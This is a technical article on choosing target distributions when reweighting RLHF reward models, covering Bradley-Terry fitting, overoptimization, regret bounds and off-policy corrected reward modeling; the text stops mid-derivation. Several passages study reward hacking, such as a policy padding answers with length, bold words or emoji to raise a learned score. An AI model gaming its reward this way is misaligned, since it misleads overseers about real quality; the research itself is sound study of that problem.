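# Choosing the target distribution when a reward model is reweighted for off-policy data

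## Reward models, distribution shift and importance weights

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People or other AI systems compare responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give each response to a prompt a single score. Developers then train the language model to raise that score. However, the compared responses come from one language model, while the reward model scores responses from another, which drifts away from the first as training goes on. A reward model that was accurate at the start can therefore become inaccurate.

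Importance weighting is a statistical technique for refitting the reward model on the old comparisons as if they had come from a different distribution. Whoever does the refitting has to choose this target distribution, which is the distribution of responses, or of pairs of responses, on which the reweighted reward model should be accurate.

### Three stages of training

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the standard three-stage procedure. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model to imitate example answers, which produces the starting policy (a policy is a rule for choosing outputs, here the language model itself). The starting policy then writes two responses to each of many prompts, a labeller picks the better one, and the developers fit the reward model to those picks. Finally, reinforcement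 learning adjusts the language model, beginning from the starting policy, so that its responses score higher under the reward model. The current policy is the language model at the present point in this third stage, and the later policy is the one that further training against the reward model will produce.

The second stage needs a rule that links scores to choices, and nearly everyone uses the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. If R is the score, then

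P(a beats b) = σ(R(a) − R(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of three gives 95. Training minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss, which for each labelled pair is

−log σ(R(winner) − R(loser)),

averaged over the data. Only differences enter, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. The reward model learns about a response only by way of some other response that a labeller set beside it.

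The reward model's score, called the proxy reward, stands in for true quality, called the gold reward. Human judgements are expensive to collect, so researchers often use a larger reward model instead, first to label the comparisons and later to grade the trained policy.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this method to measure overoptimization, where the proxy reward keeps rising during training while the gold reward stalls or falls. They used a gold model of 6 billion parameters and proxies of 3 million to 3 billion. As the policy moved away from the initial policy, the gold reward first rose and then declined, and the curves were regular enough to predict.

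The problem persists in newer work. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern across alignment methods and model sizes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward that optimization could reach grew only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. More labels of the old kind therefore help only slowly, which is one reason to make better use of existing labels.

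A reward model can do well on held-out comparisons and still fail late in training, because those comparisons, like its training data, came from the starting policy. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* that a small prediction error on such data does not by itself guarantee a good optimized policy, because optimization concentrates probability on high-scoring responses, where mild errors then matter more.

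The failure isn't inevitable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a run in which a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained for 100 steps against a judge model's score, with every sample also checked against an answer key. The score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout. But the run was short and used questions with known answers, so it is weak evidence about long training on open-ended requests.

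### The weight for a pair

Suppose the data come from a distribution p, but the loss that matters is the average under another distribution q. Write ℓ(x) for the loss on example x. Then

average of ℓ under q = Σ q(x) ℓ(x) = Σ p(x) · (q(x) / p(x)) · ℓ(x).

The last expression is an average under p, the distribution the data came from, so it is enough to multiply each example's loss by the importance weight, q(x) / p(x), and average as usual. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) states this identity for any function with a finite average, so the step does not depend on the form of the loss.

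In a reward model's training data, an example is a whole record: a prompt s, two responses a and b, and the label saying that a won. Let p(a | s) be the probability that the starting policy gives response a to prompt s, and q(a | s) the probability under the target. The two responses are independent draws, so the record's probability is a product of four factors, and its weight is the ratio

w = [P(s) · q(a | s) · q(b | s) · P(a beats b | s)] / [P(s) · p(a | s) · p(b | s) · P(a beats b | s)].

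The prompt probability cancels, and so does the label probability. What remains is

w = (q(a | s) / p(a | s)) · (q(b | s) / p(b | s)),

the product of two likelihood ratios. Ackermann and colleagues derive this weight with the current policy as q. Developers can compute it without new labels or new samples, since both language models report the probability of any given text.

The cancellation assumes that prompts arrive in the same proportions as before and that a labeller shown the same two responses chooses the same way as before. Statisticians call this situation covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label does not. Marginal reweighting means weighting a pair by the product of two separate ratios in this way. The product takes no account of whether the pair is a near tie, meaning two responses whose gold rewards are almost equal.

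The distribution p must also give positive probability to every response that q does, or the ratio is undefined. A language model with the usual softmax output gives every possible text some probability, so in theory this condition always holds. In practice, that probability may be one in a trillion, and reweighting cannot recover a response that never appeared in the data. The ratios are also volatile, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the target makes each token of a 100-token response 5 percent more likely, the response becomes about 130 times more likely, and a pair of such responses gets a weight of about 17,000.

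### Why the target matters at all

With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, every target distribution with full support has the same best fit. Suppose labellers prefer a in a given pair with probability h. A reward model that predicts m has an expected loss of −h log m − (1 − h) log(1 − m), which is smallest when m = h. The true model therefore minimises the expected loss on every pair, and so under any weighting of the pairs. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives the general argument that at every input, a wrong model's expected loss is never lower than the true model's.

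The argument fails when the model is misspecified, meaning that it cannot fit the truth everywhere and improving its accuracy in one region reduces it in another. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, recall the textbook case of a straight line fitted to a quadratic truth. If the truth is x² and the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the line with the least squared error is flat, at height 1. If the inputs are centred on 2 instead, the best line is 4x − 3. The truth is 4 at both x = 2 and x = −2. The flat line gives 1 at both points, while the new line gives 5 at the first and −11 at the second. The best line therefore depends on where the inputs fall. If the line were a reward model, only its slope would matter, since constants drop out of the Bradley-Terry loss. The flat line could not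 rank any two responses, and the steep one would rank every pair of positive inputs correctly and every pair of negative inputs backwards.

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proved that with large samples the density ratio is the best weight for a misspecified model, while a correctly specified model is best left unweighted. With a moderate sample, the best choice lies somewhere in between. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, strengthened the result for correctly specified models by showing that, for a wide class of parametric models, no method beats the unweighted fit by more than a constant factor, however far the target lies from the data. They also showed that the weighted fit is optimal in some misspecified cases.

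The case for reweighting a reward model depends on whether reward models are misspecified, and the literature disagrees on this. Ge and colleagues argue that today's models are expressive enough to count as approximately correct. Ackermann and colleagues assume that the reward model generally cannot represent the human reward, and their method, off-policy corrected reward modeling, relies on that assumption. Gogolashvili and colleagues take an intermediate position. In their analysis of kernel ridge regression, which covers both simple and very flexible models, the fit depends on the weights whenever the model cannot represent the true function, but less so as capacity grows. They also cite an experiment by Byrd and Lipton in which the weights affected a deep classifier early in training but stopped mattering once the network had separated the classes. Reweighting may therefore have little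 lasting effect on a large reward model trained to near-zero loss on its comparisons.

None of these results measures how misspecified an actual reward model is. Even a correctly specified model can be badly wrong in a region with little training data, and reweighting does not add data there.

### A running example

Suppose that, for one prompt, the gold rewards of the starting policy's responses follow a standard normal distribution, so about one response in 44 has a gold reward above 2. The starting policy generates 100,000 independent pairs of responses, and a labeller picks the preferred response in each pair with Bradley-Terry probabilities. The labeller picks the worse response in roughly 27 percent of the pairs. Both responses have gold rewards above 2 in only about 50 pairs.

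The example's set-up is fairly close to the experiments. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 comparisons and rescaled the gold rewards so that the starting policy had mean 0 and the gold scores had variance 1. Aouad and colleagues use independent normal gold rewards in their theory. The example has more pairs for each prompt than their largest dataset, which had only 300. It also describes a response by its gold reward alone, whereas real weights come from token probabilities and differ between equally good responses. Real weights will therefore be at least as uneven as those in the example.

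KL divergence measures how far a new distribution has moved from an old one. It is the average, over draws from the new distribution, of the natural logarithm of the new probability divided by the old, and its unit is the nat. Shifting the standard normal up by m without changing its spread gives a KL divergence of m²/2 nats, so a shift to a mean gold reward of 2 gives 2 nats. Aouad and colleagues prove that with normal gold rewards, a policy K nats from the starting policy can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations, so 2 nats is the smallest divergence that can reach this mean.

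The policy that reaches this limit is a tilted policy, formed by multiplying each response's probability under the starting policy by exp(reward/temperature) and then normalizing. Higuchi and colleagues use it as the exact solution of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. In the example, with a perfect reward model, a temperature of one half moves the mean to 2, and lower temperatures move it further.

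Best-of-n draws n responses from the starting policy, without any training, and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. This multiplies a response's probability density by n·Fⁿ⁻¹, where F is the share of responses that score below it. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the kept responses gives a KL divergence from the starting policy of log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 16 that is 1.84 nats, and for n = 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, it is about 10. The formula does not depend on how the scores are distributed, as long as no two are equal. Comparing KL divergences across methods is risky, however, because in Gao and colleagues' experiments reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain.

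Moving the target distribution further from the starting one tends to make the weights more uneven. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* notes that the weighted fit can become more variable when a few examples receive very large weights. Effective sample size measures this loss as the number of equally weighted examples that would carry as much information as the weighted set. It equals the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Four examples with weights 3, 1, 1 and 1 therefore have an effective sample size of 36/12 = 3. If one weight is much larger than all the others combined, the effective sample size falls towards 1, whatever the size of the dataset.

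Four target distributions are serious candidates, and researchers have hardly compared them directly. The first is the current policy, whose responses the reward model has to score at this point in training. The second is the later policy that those scores will produce, where the reward model's next mistakes will appear. The third is the distribution of best-of-n samples, which represents an optimizer that searches near the starting policy, at a distance fixed in advance by n. The fourth is the highest-scoring tail, which includes only responses above some high score, on the view that an optimizer ends up there whichever path it takes.

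## Which reward errors the optimizer acts on

Reweighting makes a reward model more accurate in some regions and less accurate in others, so it helps only if the errors it removes would have changed the trained policy. Which errors change the policy depends on the optimizer, and the three derivations below identify them. For a single prompt, R(a) is the proxy reward of response a, G(a) is its gold reward, and e(a) = R(a) − G(a) is the error, which is positive where the reward model overestimates. With many prompts, the results hold for each prompt and on average.

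### A training step depends on a covariance

Policy-gradient methods, the usual way to train language models by reinforcement learning, repeatedly move the model's parameters in the direction that raises the average score fastest. Let π(a) be the probability that the current policy gives response a, and let g(a) be the gradient of log π(a) with respect to the parameters, which is the direction that makes a more likely. The gradient of π(a) equals π(a) g(a), so the gradient of the average score is

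Σ π(a) R(a) g(a) = average of R · g under π.

The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their gradients add up to 0, and g therefore has an average of 0 under π. A covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. Here the second part is 0, which leaves

gradient = Cov(R, g) under π.

Substituting R = G + e splits this into the gradient that the gold reward would give plus an error term, Cov(e, g).

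An error that is the same for every response to a prompt has zero covariance with g, so it has no effect. This is fortunate because the Bradley-Terry loss does not determine that constant. An error that varies between responses also has no effect if it is uncorrelated with every direction in which the policy can move. No component of the error term can exceed the standard deviation of e under the current policy times the standard deviation of that component of g.

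Suppose responses in the running example also differ in length, independently of their gold reward, and the reward model adds half a point for each standard deviation of length. Training can shift the mean gold reward and the mean length separately. For a normal variable with unit variance, the component of g for a shift in the mean is the variable minus its mean. The gradient is then 1 for quality, which is correct, and 0.5 for length, which should be 0, so the policy learns to write longer answers. If the reward model had instead added half a point for a long prompt, the error would have been constant within each prompt and harmless. Real policies pick up habits of this kind. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a policy that fills its answers with bold words or emoji to raise its learned reward.

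### When the plain ratio is the right weight

Someone who knew the gold rewards could choose a fit that makes the error term vanish. In 2000, Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved this for learned estimates of the long-run value of an action. When a reward model scores whole responses, that value is simply the reward. Let the reward model be linear in the policy's own gradient features, R(a) = w · g(a) + c, and choose w to minimize the average squared error under π. At the minimum the derivative with respect to w is zero, which means that

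average of (G(a) − R(a)) g(a) under π = 0.

The left side is −Cov(e, g). The training step on this reward model therefore equals the step on the gold reward, no matter how badly the model scores individual responses. This holds for any constant c, even if c differs between prompts.

The previous section fitted a straight line to a quadratic reward. Let x be some property of a response, let the gold reward be x², and let training shift the mean m of x. The gradient of the mean gold reward with respect to m is then 2m. At m = 2 the true gradient is 4, and the best-fitting line, 4x − 3, gives the same gradient even though it scores nearly every response wrongly. At m = 0 the best fit is a flat line, which correctly gives a gradient of 0. But once the policy has reached m = 1, the true gradient is 2 and that flat line still gives 0.

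This is a strong argument for the current policy as the target, since weighting by the ratio of current to starting probabilities imitates a fit on the current policy's own responses. Real reward models meet its conditions only partly. The result from Sutton and colleagues requires features that match the policy's, but a reward model is usually a separate network with its own features. It also trains on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. For two independent responses a and b from π, the average of (e(a) − e(b))(g(a) − g(b)) is twice Cov(e, g), so a squared-error fit to score differences would keep the guarantee. The Bradley-Terry loss instead penalizes errors in the predicted probability, which changes by about 0.25 per point of score difference when scores are nearly equal but by only 0.045 per point near a gap of three points. The fit therefore corrects score errors less strongly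 between clearly unequal responses, and the cancellation becomes approximate.

The model needs a different weighting when it is used for off-policy evaluation, which uses records from an old policy to estimate how well a new policy would do. A doubly robust estimator starts from the model's predictions and corrects them with the recorded outcomes, weighted by probability ratios. It is right on average if either the model or the ratios are right. Farajtabar, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2018), in *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation*, asked which fit of the model gives this estimator the least variance.

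The simplest case has a new policy that always picks one action, which the old policy picked with probability b. If a record contains that action, the estimate is the model's prediction plus 1/b times the prediction's shortfall, and otherwise it is the prediction alone. An error e in the model then adds e²(1 − b)/b to the variance. Only a share b of the records contain the action, so a regression on those records must give each one a further factor of 1/b. The best weight is therefore

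(1 − b)/b², where the plain ratio is 1/b.

The best weight and the ratio are equal at b = 0.5. At b = 0.1 the best weight is 90 and the ratio is 10, while at b = 0.9 the best weight is 0.12 and the ratio is 1.1. If the new policy randomizes, the variance includes the model's squared errors multiplied by the square of the ratio, minus a term for the average error.

Farajtabar and colleagues tested this on classification datasets converted into one-step decision problems. On handwritten digits, with an old policy that chose at random, the typical error of the estimate was 0.041 with an unweighted model, 0.031 with a ratio-weighted model and 0.014 with the variance-minimizing weights. The advantage was smaller on other datasets, and in one sequential task, ModelWin, the model alone beat every estimator that used ratios.

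Reinforcement learning from human feedback normally scores fresh responses without using old labels to correct the scores, so these weights don't carry over directly. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a more closely related method, which trains a second, more flexible model of the labellers' preferences and uses its predictions to cancel noise in the reward model's loss. The policy's loss of gold reward then comes mainly from misspecification, which does not shrink with more data, and from the variance of the reward model's parameters, weighted by the curvature of the policy's true value. A parameter error therefore reduces gold reward more where that value bends sharply. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, 77 to 81 percent of the resulting responses beat those of the baselines. However,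 the method keeps the starting policy as its target, so these results don't test a shifted target.

### The final regret depends on two policies

The covariance describes one step. For the end of training, let J_G(π) and J_R(π) be the average gold and proxy reward of a policy π. Let π* be the best available policy by gold reward and π̂ the policy that maximizes the proxy reward. The regret, which is the gold reward lost by training on the proxy, splits into three differences:

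J_G(π*) − J_G(π̂) = [J_G(π*) − J_R(π*)] + [J_R(π*) − J_R(π̂)] + [J_R(π̂) − J_G(π̂)].

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because π̂ has the highest proxy reward of all. Dropping it gives

regret ≤ (average underestimate under π*) + (average overestimate under π̂).

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, derive the general version for multi-step decisions. They call the error on the learned policy "spurious correlation", because sparse data can make a poor option look good by chance. They call the error on the best policy "intrinsic uncertainty". A third term accounts for an optimizer that stops short of the maximum.

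Chance alone can produce a large overestimate. Suppose that 1,000 responses have equal gold rewards and that the reward model's errors are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The top-scoring response's score will then be about 1.6 too high, but the regret is zero because every response is equally good. The bound is loose by exactly the amount by which the proxy reward favours π̂ over π*, so it is more useful for locating dangerous errors than for predicting regret.

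Developers can directly check only one of the two terms. After training, they can sample π̂, label its responses and find the overestimates, but they cannot sample π* because finding it is the goal of training. If the reward model underestimates a kind of response, training drives the policy away from it, so the policy's later samples don't reveal the mistake. Weighting the data toward the policy that training produces therefore addresses the overestimate but may leave the underestimate uncorrected.

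One remedy is pessimism, or lowering the scores wherever the data are sparse. Jin and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty removes the overestimate term, but that no method can remove the other term, which depends on how well the data cover the best policy. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies the idea to language models by fine-tuning the reward model to be pessimistic and then optimizing against it without further penalty. The method is guaranteed to produce a good policy if the dataset covers some good policy well, but the proof assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward. This assumption rules out the misspecification that motivates reweighting.

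### With a KL penalty, errors count exponentially

Most training runs subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy p. With temperature τ, the objective is the average reward minus τ times the KL divergence from p. The optimum is the tilted policy, p(a) exp(R(a)/τ) / Z, with Z as the normalizing constant. To see this, take its logarithm and substitute it into the objective, which becomes

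τ log Z − τ × (KL divergence of π from the tilted policy).

The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are equal, so the tilted policy is the only optimum.

The identity also gives the regret. Let π_R be the tilted policy for the proxy reward and π_G the tilted policy for the gold reward. The loss from training on the proxy is τ times the KL divergence of π_R from π_G, or, in terms of the error,

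regret = average of e under π_R + τ log(average of exp(−e/τ) under π_R).

A constant error cancels here as well. Expanding the logarithm to second order, with the exact remainder, turns the expression into

regret = (variance of e) / 2τ,

where the variance is under the tilted policy for some reward between the proxy and the gold. So the errors count squared, and they count in a region that the tilt selects. Zhao and colleagues exploit the square. Sampling error in the scores shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so the regret shrinks in proportion to the number itself. They prove that reaching a small regret ε takes on the order of 1/ε labels, where earlier analyses needed 1/ε². Their proof assumes that the reward model can represent the truth, and that no single response has a squared error many times larger than the average under the starting policy.

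The region can lie far from the data. In the running example, suppose the reward model scores a response of gold reward x as x − x²/4. The score rises until x = 2 and then falls, so a response with a gold reward of 4 scores the same as one with a gold reward of 0. At a temperature of one half, this reward model produces a policy with a mean gold reward of 1, compared with 2 for the best policy, and the regret, including the penalty, is 0.30. The variance of the error is 0.125 under the starting policy and 1.125, nine times as much, under the best policy. The reward model underestimates the trained policy's responses by 0.375 on average and the best policy's by 1.25. Most of the damage therefore comes from errors on responses that neither the starting policy nor the trained policy often produces.

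Because the tilt is exponential, a reward error on a rare response can also have a large effect on the optimal policy. Suppose the temperature is the same and the reward model is right except on one response of average quality, which has a starting probability of one in a million and gets a score of 8. The tilt multiplies that probability by e¹⁶ before normalizing, and the optimal policy gives this response 55 percent of the time. *Iterative Data Smoothing* considers the case where the penalty has no effect. The optimal policy then picks the response with the highest estimated reward, so a single large error can decide the outcome.

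### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Training would end at the tilted policy if it ran to convergence. Real runs stop earlier, so the path training takes also matters. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses that path. Its theory covers a single prompt with a finite list of outputs. Each output y has a feature vector φ(y), and its logit is the inner product of φ(y) with the parameters. The probability of y is proportional to the exponential of its logit. Training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps, without a KL penalty, and rewards lie between −1 and 1.

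In this setting the covariance becomes an equation of motion for each logit. Let the advantage A(y) be the output's proxy reward minus the policy's current average proxy reward. Then

rate of change of y's logit = π(y) A(y) |φ(y)|² + Σ π(z) A(z) φ(z) · φ(y),

where the sum runs over all other outputs z. An output gains from its own advantage in proportion to its own probability, and it also gains or loses through outputs with similar features.

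An error in an output's score usually does little harm if the score is below the initial average proxy reward. The output's advantage starts negative and stays negative, because exact gradient training never lowers the average. The output generally gains no probability, so it makes little difference how far below the average its score is. The exceptions are an output that is really the best one and an output whose features resemble those of high-scoring outputs.

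The other benign kind is an error on outputs that are improbable at the start. Shang and colleagues prove that if the proxy and gold rewards differ only on a set of outputs with a small enough initial probability, training on either reward gives nearly the same policy. The theorem covers only a limited training time, so it doesn't contradict the example of the one-in-a-million response that took 55 percent of the tilted policy. The initial probability the theorem allows shrinks exponentially with training time. With feature vectors of length 1, reward errors of at most 1 and a tolerance of 1 percent between the two policies, the limit is about one in a million at time 1 and one in 24 billion at time 2. A long enough run can therefore still find the rare response. The limit applies to the whole set, so all the answers that share a rewarded habit, such as heavy use of bold type, may together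 exceed it even if a single strange text would not.

Surprisingly, some reward errors can help the policy reach the best output. Suppose that the best output has a gold reward of 1 and an initial probability of 0.05, a mediocre output has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.5, and three bad outputs with rewards of −1 share the rest. The average reward is 0. With unrelated features of length 1, the best output's logit rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, while the mediocre one's rises eight times as fast, at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The probability of the best output therefore falls at first, even though the reward is perfectly accurate. Shang and colleagues ran this case and saw the policy settle on the mediocre output and stall there. When they wrongly scored the mediocre output at −1, the initial average fell to −0.9, only the best output had a positive advantage, and the policy moved directly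 to it.

The theorem shows that the delay becomes arbitrarily long as the best output's initial probability P goes to zero. Training takes time of at least order P^(−14/13) with the accurate reward and at most order P^(−1) with the wrong one. Ignoring constants, these bounds differ by a factor of only about 3 when P is one in a million, although the real delay could be longer than the bounds imply. The benefit of the wrong reward also depends on the outputs' features. If the mediocre output's features point away from the best output's, the delay gets worse. If their features are very similar, learning the mediocre output helps the policy learn the best one, and a low score for the mediocre output can keep the policy from ever reaching the best.

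There are two kinds of harmful reward errors. The first scores a bad output above the best one, which leads to ordinary reward hacking. The second gives a bad output a middling score, which is a subtler problem. If that output is initially more likely than the best one, the policy can stall on it.

Shang and colleagues tested the stalling effect on a 1.7-billion-parameter language model that had to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only full success could teach it both. But the stricter reward succeeded in only about half of the runs in that setting, and with some other pairs of constraints it failed where half credit worked. So the effect occurs outside the linear theory, but not reliably enough to serve as a rule.

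### Accuracy that allows for harm

The usual measure of a reward model is its ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it scores the preferred response highest. Shang and colleagues modify it in two ways. Harm-aware accuracy also counts a comparison as correct if every rejected response scores below the policy's average score for that prompt, estimated from ten samples. The weighted versions multiply each comparison by the probabilities of its responses under the policy, averaged per token so that long responses don't get weights close to zero. This weighting is based on the idea that errors on improbable responses are harmless.

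To test these measures, they trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters against each of 13 reward models, using prompts from the public UltraFeedback dataset. Another reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the gold reward. They then correlated each accuracy measure with the gain in gold reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually did better than plain accuracy, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. Weighting by probability did not consistently help, which is some evidence that errors on improbable responses are not the main reason ranking accuracy predicts the gain so badly. This isn't a direct test of importance weighting, because the per-token average flattens the weights and they did not refit a reward model.

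The correlations don't show how much the results vary between models. Choosing the reward model with the highest plain accuracy would have lost 26 percent of the best available gain for the larger Llama model and 18 percent for the smaller one. Choosing by harm-aware accuracy would have selected the best reward model in both cases. For the OLMo model, however, it would have lost 22 percent, compared with 16 percent for plain accuracy. For Qwen, both measures lead to the same choice.

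A reward model with 1.8 billion parameters gives the clearest evidence that errors matter only in relation to a policy. Its plain accuracy was 82.8 percent for all four policies, because that metric doesn't depend on the policy. Yet it gave the largest gain of all 13 reward models for OLMo and the worst result for the other three policies. For the smaller Llama model, it lowered the gold reward by 1.9, while every other reward model raised it by between 0.35 and 0.46. Its harm-aware accuracy for that policy ranked joint eighth of 13, so that metric didn't reveal the problem either.

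The choice of prompts also mattered. When Shang and colleagues computed the measures on RewardBench2, a standard benchmark with its own prompts, the measures predicted training results much less well, and the correlations turned negative. Reweighting the responses to old prompts cannot correct a mismatch in the prompts themselves.

Shang and colleagues state that their theory covers only linear softmax policies, exact gradients and one prompt at a time. They saw the same stalling when they repeated the small experiment with gradients estimated from samples, but they have no theorem for neural networks or for errors that interact across prompts. Their theory suggests that the target distribution should favor responses that the policy already gives with fair probability and that the reward model scores above the policy's average. This is a conjecture, because they used their categories to judge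 finished reward models and did not train one with weights based on them.

### Optimizers and the regions where their errors count

Best-of-n needs no gradient and uses only the order of the scores. A distortion that preserves this order, such as compressing the high scores without creating ties, doesn't change the response it selects, but would change the tilted policy. For every optimizer in the table, including best-of-n, an error that is constant within a prompt has no effect.

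| Optimizer | What it uses from the scores | Where errors count | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy-gradient step | Covariance with the gradient of the log-probability | Responses of the current policy | Exact derivation |
| Policy gradient for a limited time | Probability times advantage, added up along the route | Responses that are likely at the start and score above the running average | Proof by Shang and colleagues for linear softmax policies; weak correlations in real models |
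| Full optimization with a KL penalty | Exponential of the score over the temperature | Tilted policies for rewards between the proxy and the gold | Exact derivation |
| Full optimization without a penalty | The highest score only | The top-scoring response, and the best response if its score is too low | Two-policy regret bound |
| Best-of-n | Order of the scores among n draws | Roughly the top 1/n of the starting policy's responses by score, and good responses that a low score keeps out of it | Follows from the definition |

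## Correcting toward the current policy

Each training step depends on the reward model's errors on the current policy's responses, so the current policy is the natural first candidate for the target. Ackermann and colleagues tried this on language models with their method, off-policy corrected reward modeling. In *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020) developed an earlier version of the idea for designing proteins and materials, where the optimizer also moves away from the old data.

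### Autofocused oracles

Suppose a designer wants a superconductor that works at high temperatures. Laboratory measurements are slow, so the designer trains a regression model, called the oracle, on already measured materials. The designer then updates a search model, a probability distribution over candidate materials, step by step to favor candidates with high oracle scores. No new measurements are taken during the search. The oracle corresponds to the reward model and the search model to the policy.

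Fannjiang and Listgarten treat this as a game. One player sets the search model and tries to maximize the share of candidates that meet the design goal according to the oracle. The other player sets the oracle and tries to minimize the oracle gap, which is the average of

|true probability that x meets the goal − oracle's probability that x meets the goal|

over candidates x from the search model. The players' aims differ without being opposite, so the game is not zero-sum. The authors look for a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only their own choice.

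If the oracle gap is ε, the search model's true success rate is within ε of the rate the oracle predicts. A small gap means the prediction is accurate, but the designs can still be bad. For example, the gap is zero if every candidate fails and the oracle predicts exactly that. Fannjiang and Listgarten have no way to estimate the gap, because it depends on the unknown truth.

They minimize an upper bound on it instead. Take the KL divergence between the true distribution of measurements and the oracle's predicted distribution, and average it over the search model's candidates. If this average is ε nats, the oracle gap is at most √(ε/2). Minimizing the average divergence is the same as maximizing the average log-probability that the oracle gives to the measurements. Since the measurements come from the training distribution, each needs an importance weight, and the refit maximizes

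Σ (search density of xᵢ / training density of xᵢ) · log P_oracle(yᵢ | xᵢ).

Fannjiang and Listgarten repeat this refit after every step of the search and call the procedure autofocusing.

The bound also applies to reward models, because the Bradley-Terry loss is also a negative log-probability. If a reward model's average loss on the current policy's pairs is within 0.02 nats of the lowest possible loss, its predicted choice probabilities are wrong by at most 0.1 on average. A misspecified model may never get within 0.02 nats, regardless of how the data is weighted.

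The first experiment used one input dimension. The true curve had a broad peak at 5 and a higher, sharper one at 7, and the training inputs came from a normal distribution centred on 3. With autofocusing, the search model put more of its probability near the higher peak. Fannjiang and Listgarten then varied the spread of the training inputs and the noise in the labels, with 50 trials for each setting. Autofocusing helped on average in every setting, and most when the data were moderately informative. It helped little when the training inputs never came near the peak or already covered it. In a few trials with narrow inputs it did harm, because very uneven weights made the refitted oracle less certain. The oracle was a kernel ridge regression, which gives the same fit whenever the data and weights are the same, so the gain must have come from the weights.

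The larger experiment used 21,263 superconductors. A model fitted to the whole dataset supplied the "true" critical temperatures, which are the highest temperatures at which the materials superconduct. The training data resembled only the 80 percent of materials with the lowest critical temperatures. Fannjiang and Listgarten ran six search methods with and without autofocusing and raised the weights to the power 0.2 to make them less uneven. For the method they recommend, Conditioning by Adaptive Sampling, autofocusing raised the median true temperature of the top-rated designs from 51.5 to 76.4 kelvin and the share of those designs that beat the best training label from 0.11 to 3.78 percent.

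Raw weights also worked for five of the six methods, with somewhat smaller gains. The sixth, an aggressive optimizer called CMA-ES, lost almost all of its gain, probably because it moved far from the data and so made the weights very uneven. Each material in this experiment was a list of only 60 numbers, and raw weights should cause more trouble with the token-by-token probabilities of a language model.

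One result complicates the idea that autofocusing works by making the oracle more accurate. With autofocusing, reward-weighted regression, which weights samples by the exponential of their predicted score much as a tilted policy does, improved from a median of 43.4 kelvin to 71.4. But the oracle's typical error on that method's own samples rose from 7.4 to 12.7 kelvin. The lower error is about the same as the original oracle's error on held-out training data, which suggests that the search without autofocusing stayed close to that data. An oracle that guides a search far from the training data can therefore have a higher measured error than one that keeps the search nearby, if each is measured on the samples it leads to.

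### Off-policy corrected reward modeling, step by step

Ackermann and colleagues start from the misspecification argument. Even with unlimited comparisons from the starting policy, an ordinary fit converges to the reward model that suits that policy, while the weighted fit converges to the one that suits the current policy.

Strictly, the weights change after every policy update, but refitting a reward model that often would cost too much. The method therefore works in rounds:

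1. Fit the reward model to the comparisons. In the first round the current policy is the starting policy, so every weight is 1.
2. Train the policy against this reward model for a fixed number of sampled responses, k. The language-model experiments used k = 100,000.
3. Compute the probabilities of both responses in every old pair under the current policy and under the starting policy, and refit the reward model with the resulting weights.
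4. Change the KL penalty so that it measures distance from the current policy instead of the starting policy.
5. Reset the value function and the optimizer's stored averages, then return to step 2.

The policy training in step 2 normally uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can move the policy. The value function in step 5 is a separate network that predicts the average score the policy will get on a prompt. PPO uses this prediction to calculate whether a response scored better or worse than usual, and the old prediction is wrong once the scores come from a new reward model. The full method takes modestly longer than PPO alone. On eight graphics processors, three rounds of it took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for PPO.

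Step 4 follows from the purpose of the penalty, which is to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. If the refit has moved that region, the penalty should move too. However, this step also changes the optimization problem in a way that has nothing to do with accuracy. Suppose each round runs until it reaches its optimum. With temperature τ, the first round ends at the starting policy tilted by exp(R₁/τ), and the next tilts that result by exp(R₂/τ). After m rounds the policy is proportional to

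p(a) · exp((R₁(a) + … + R_m(a)) / τ).

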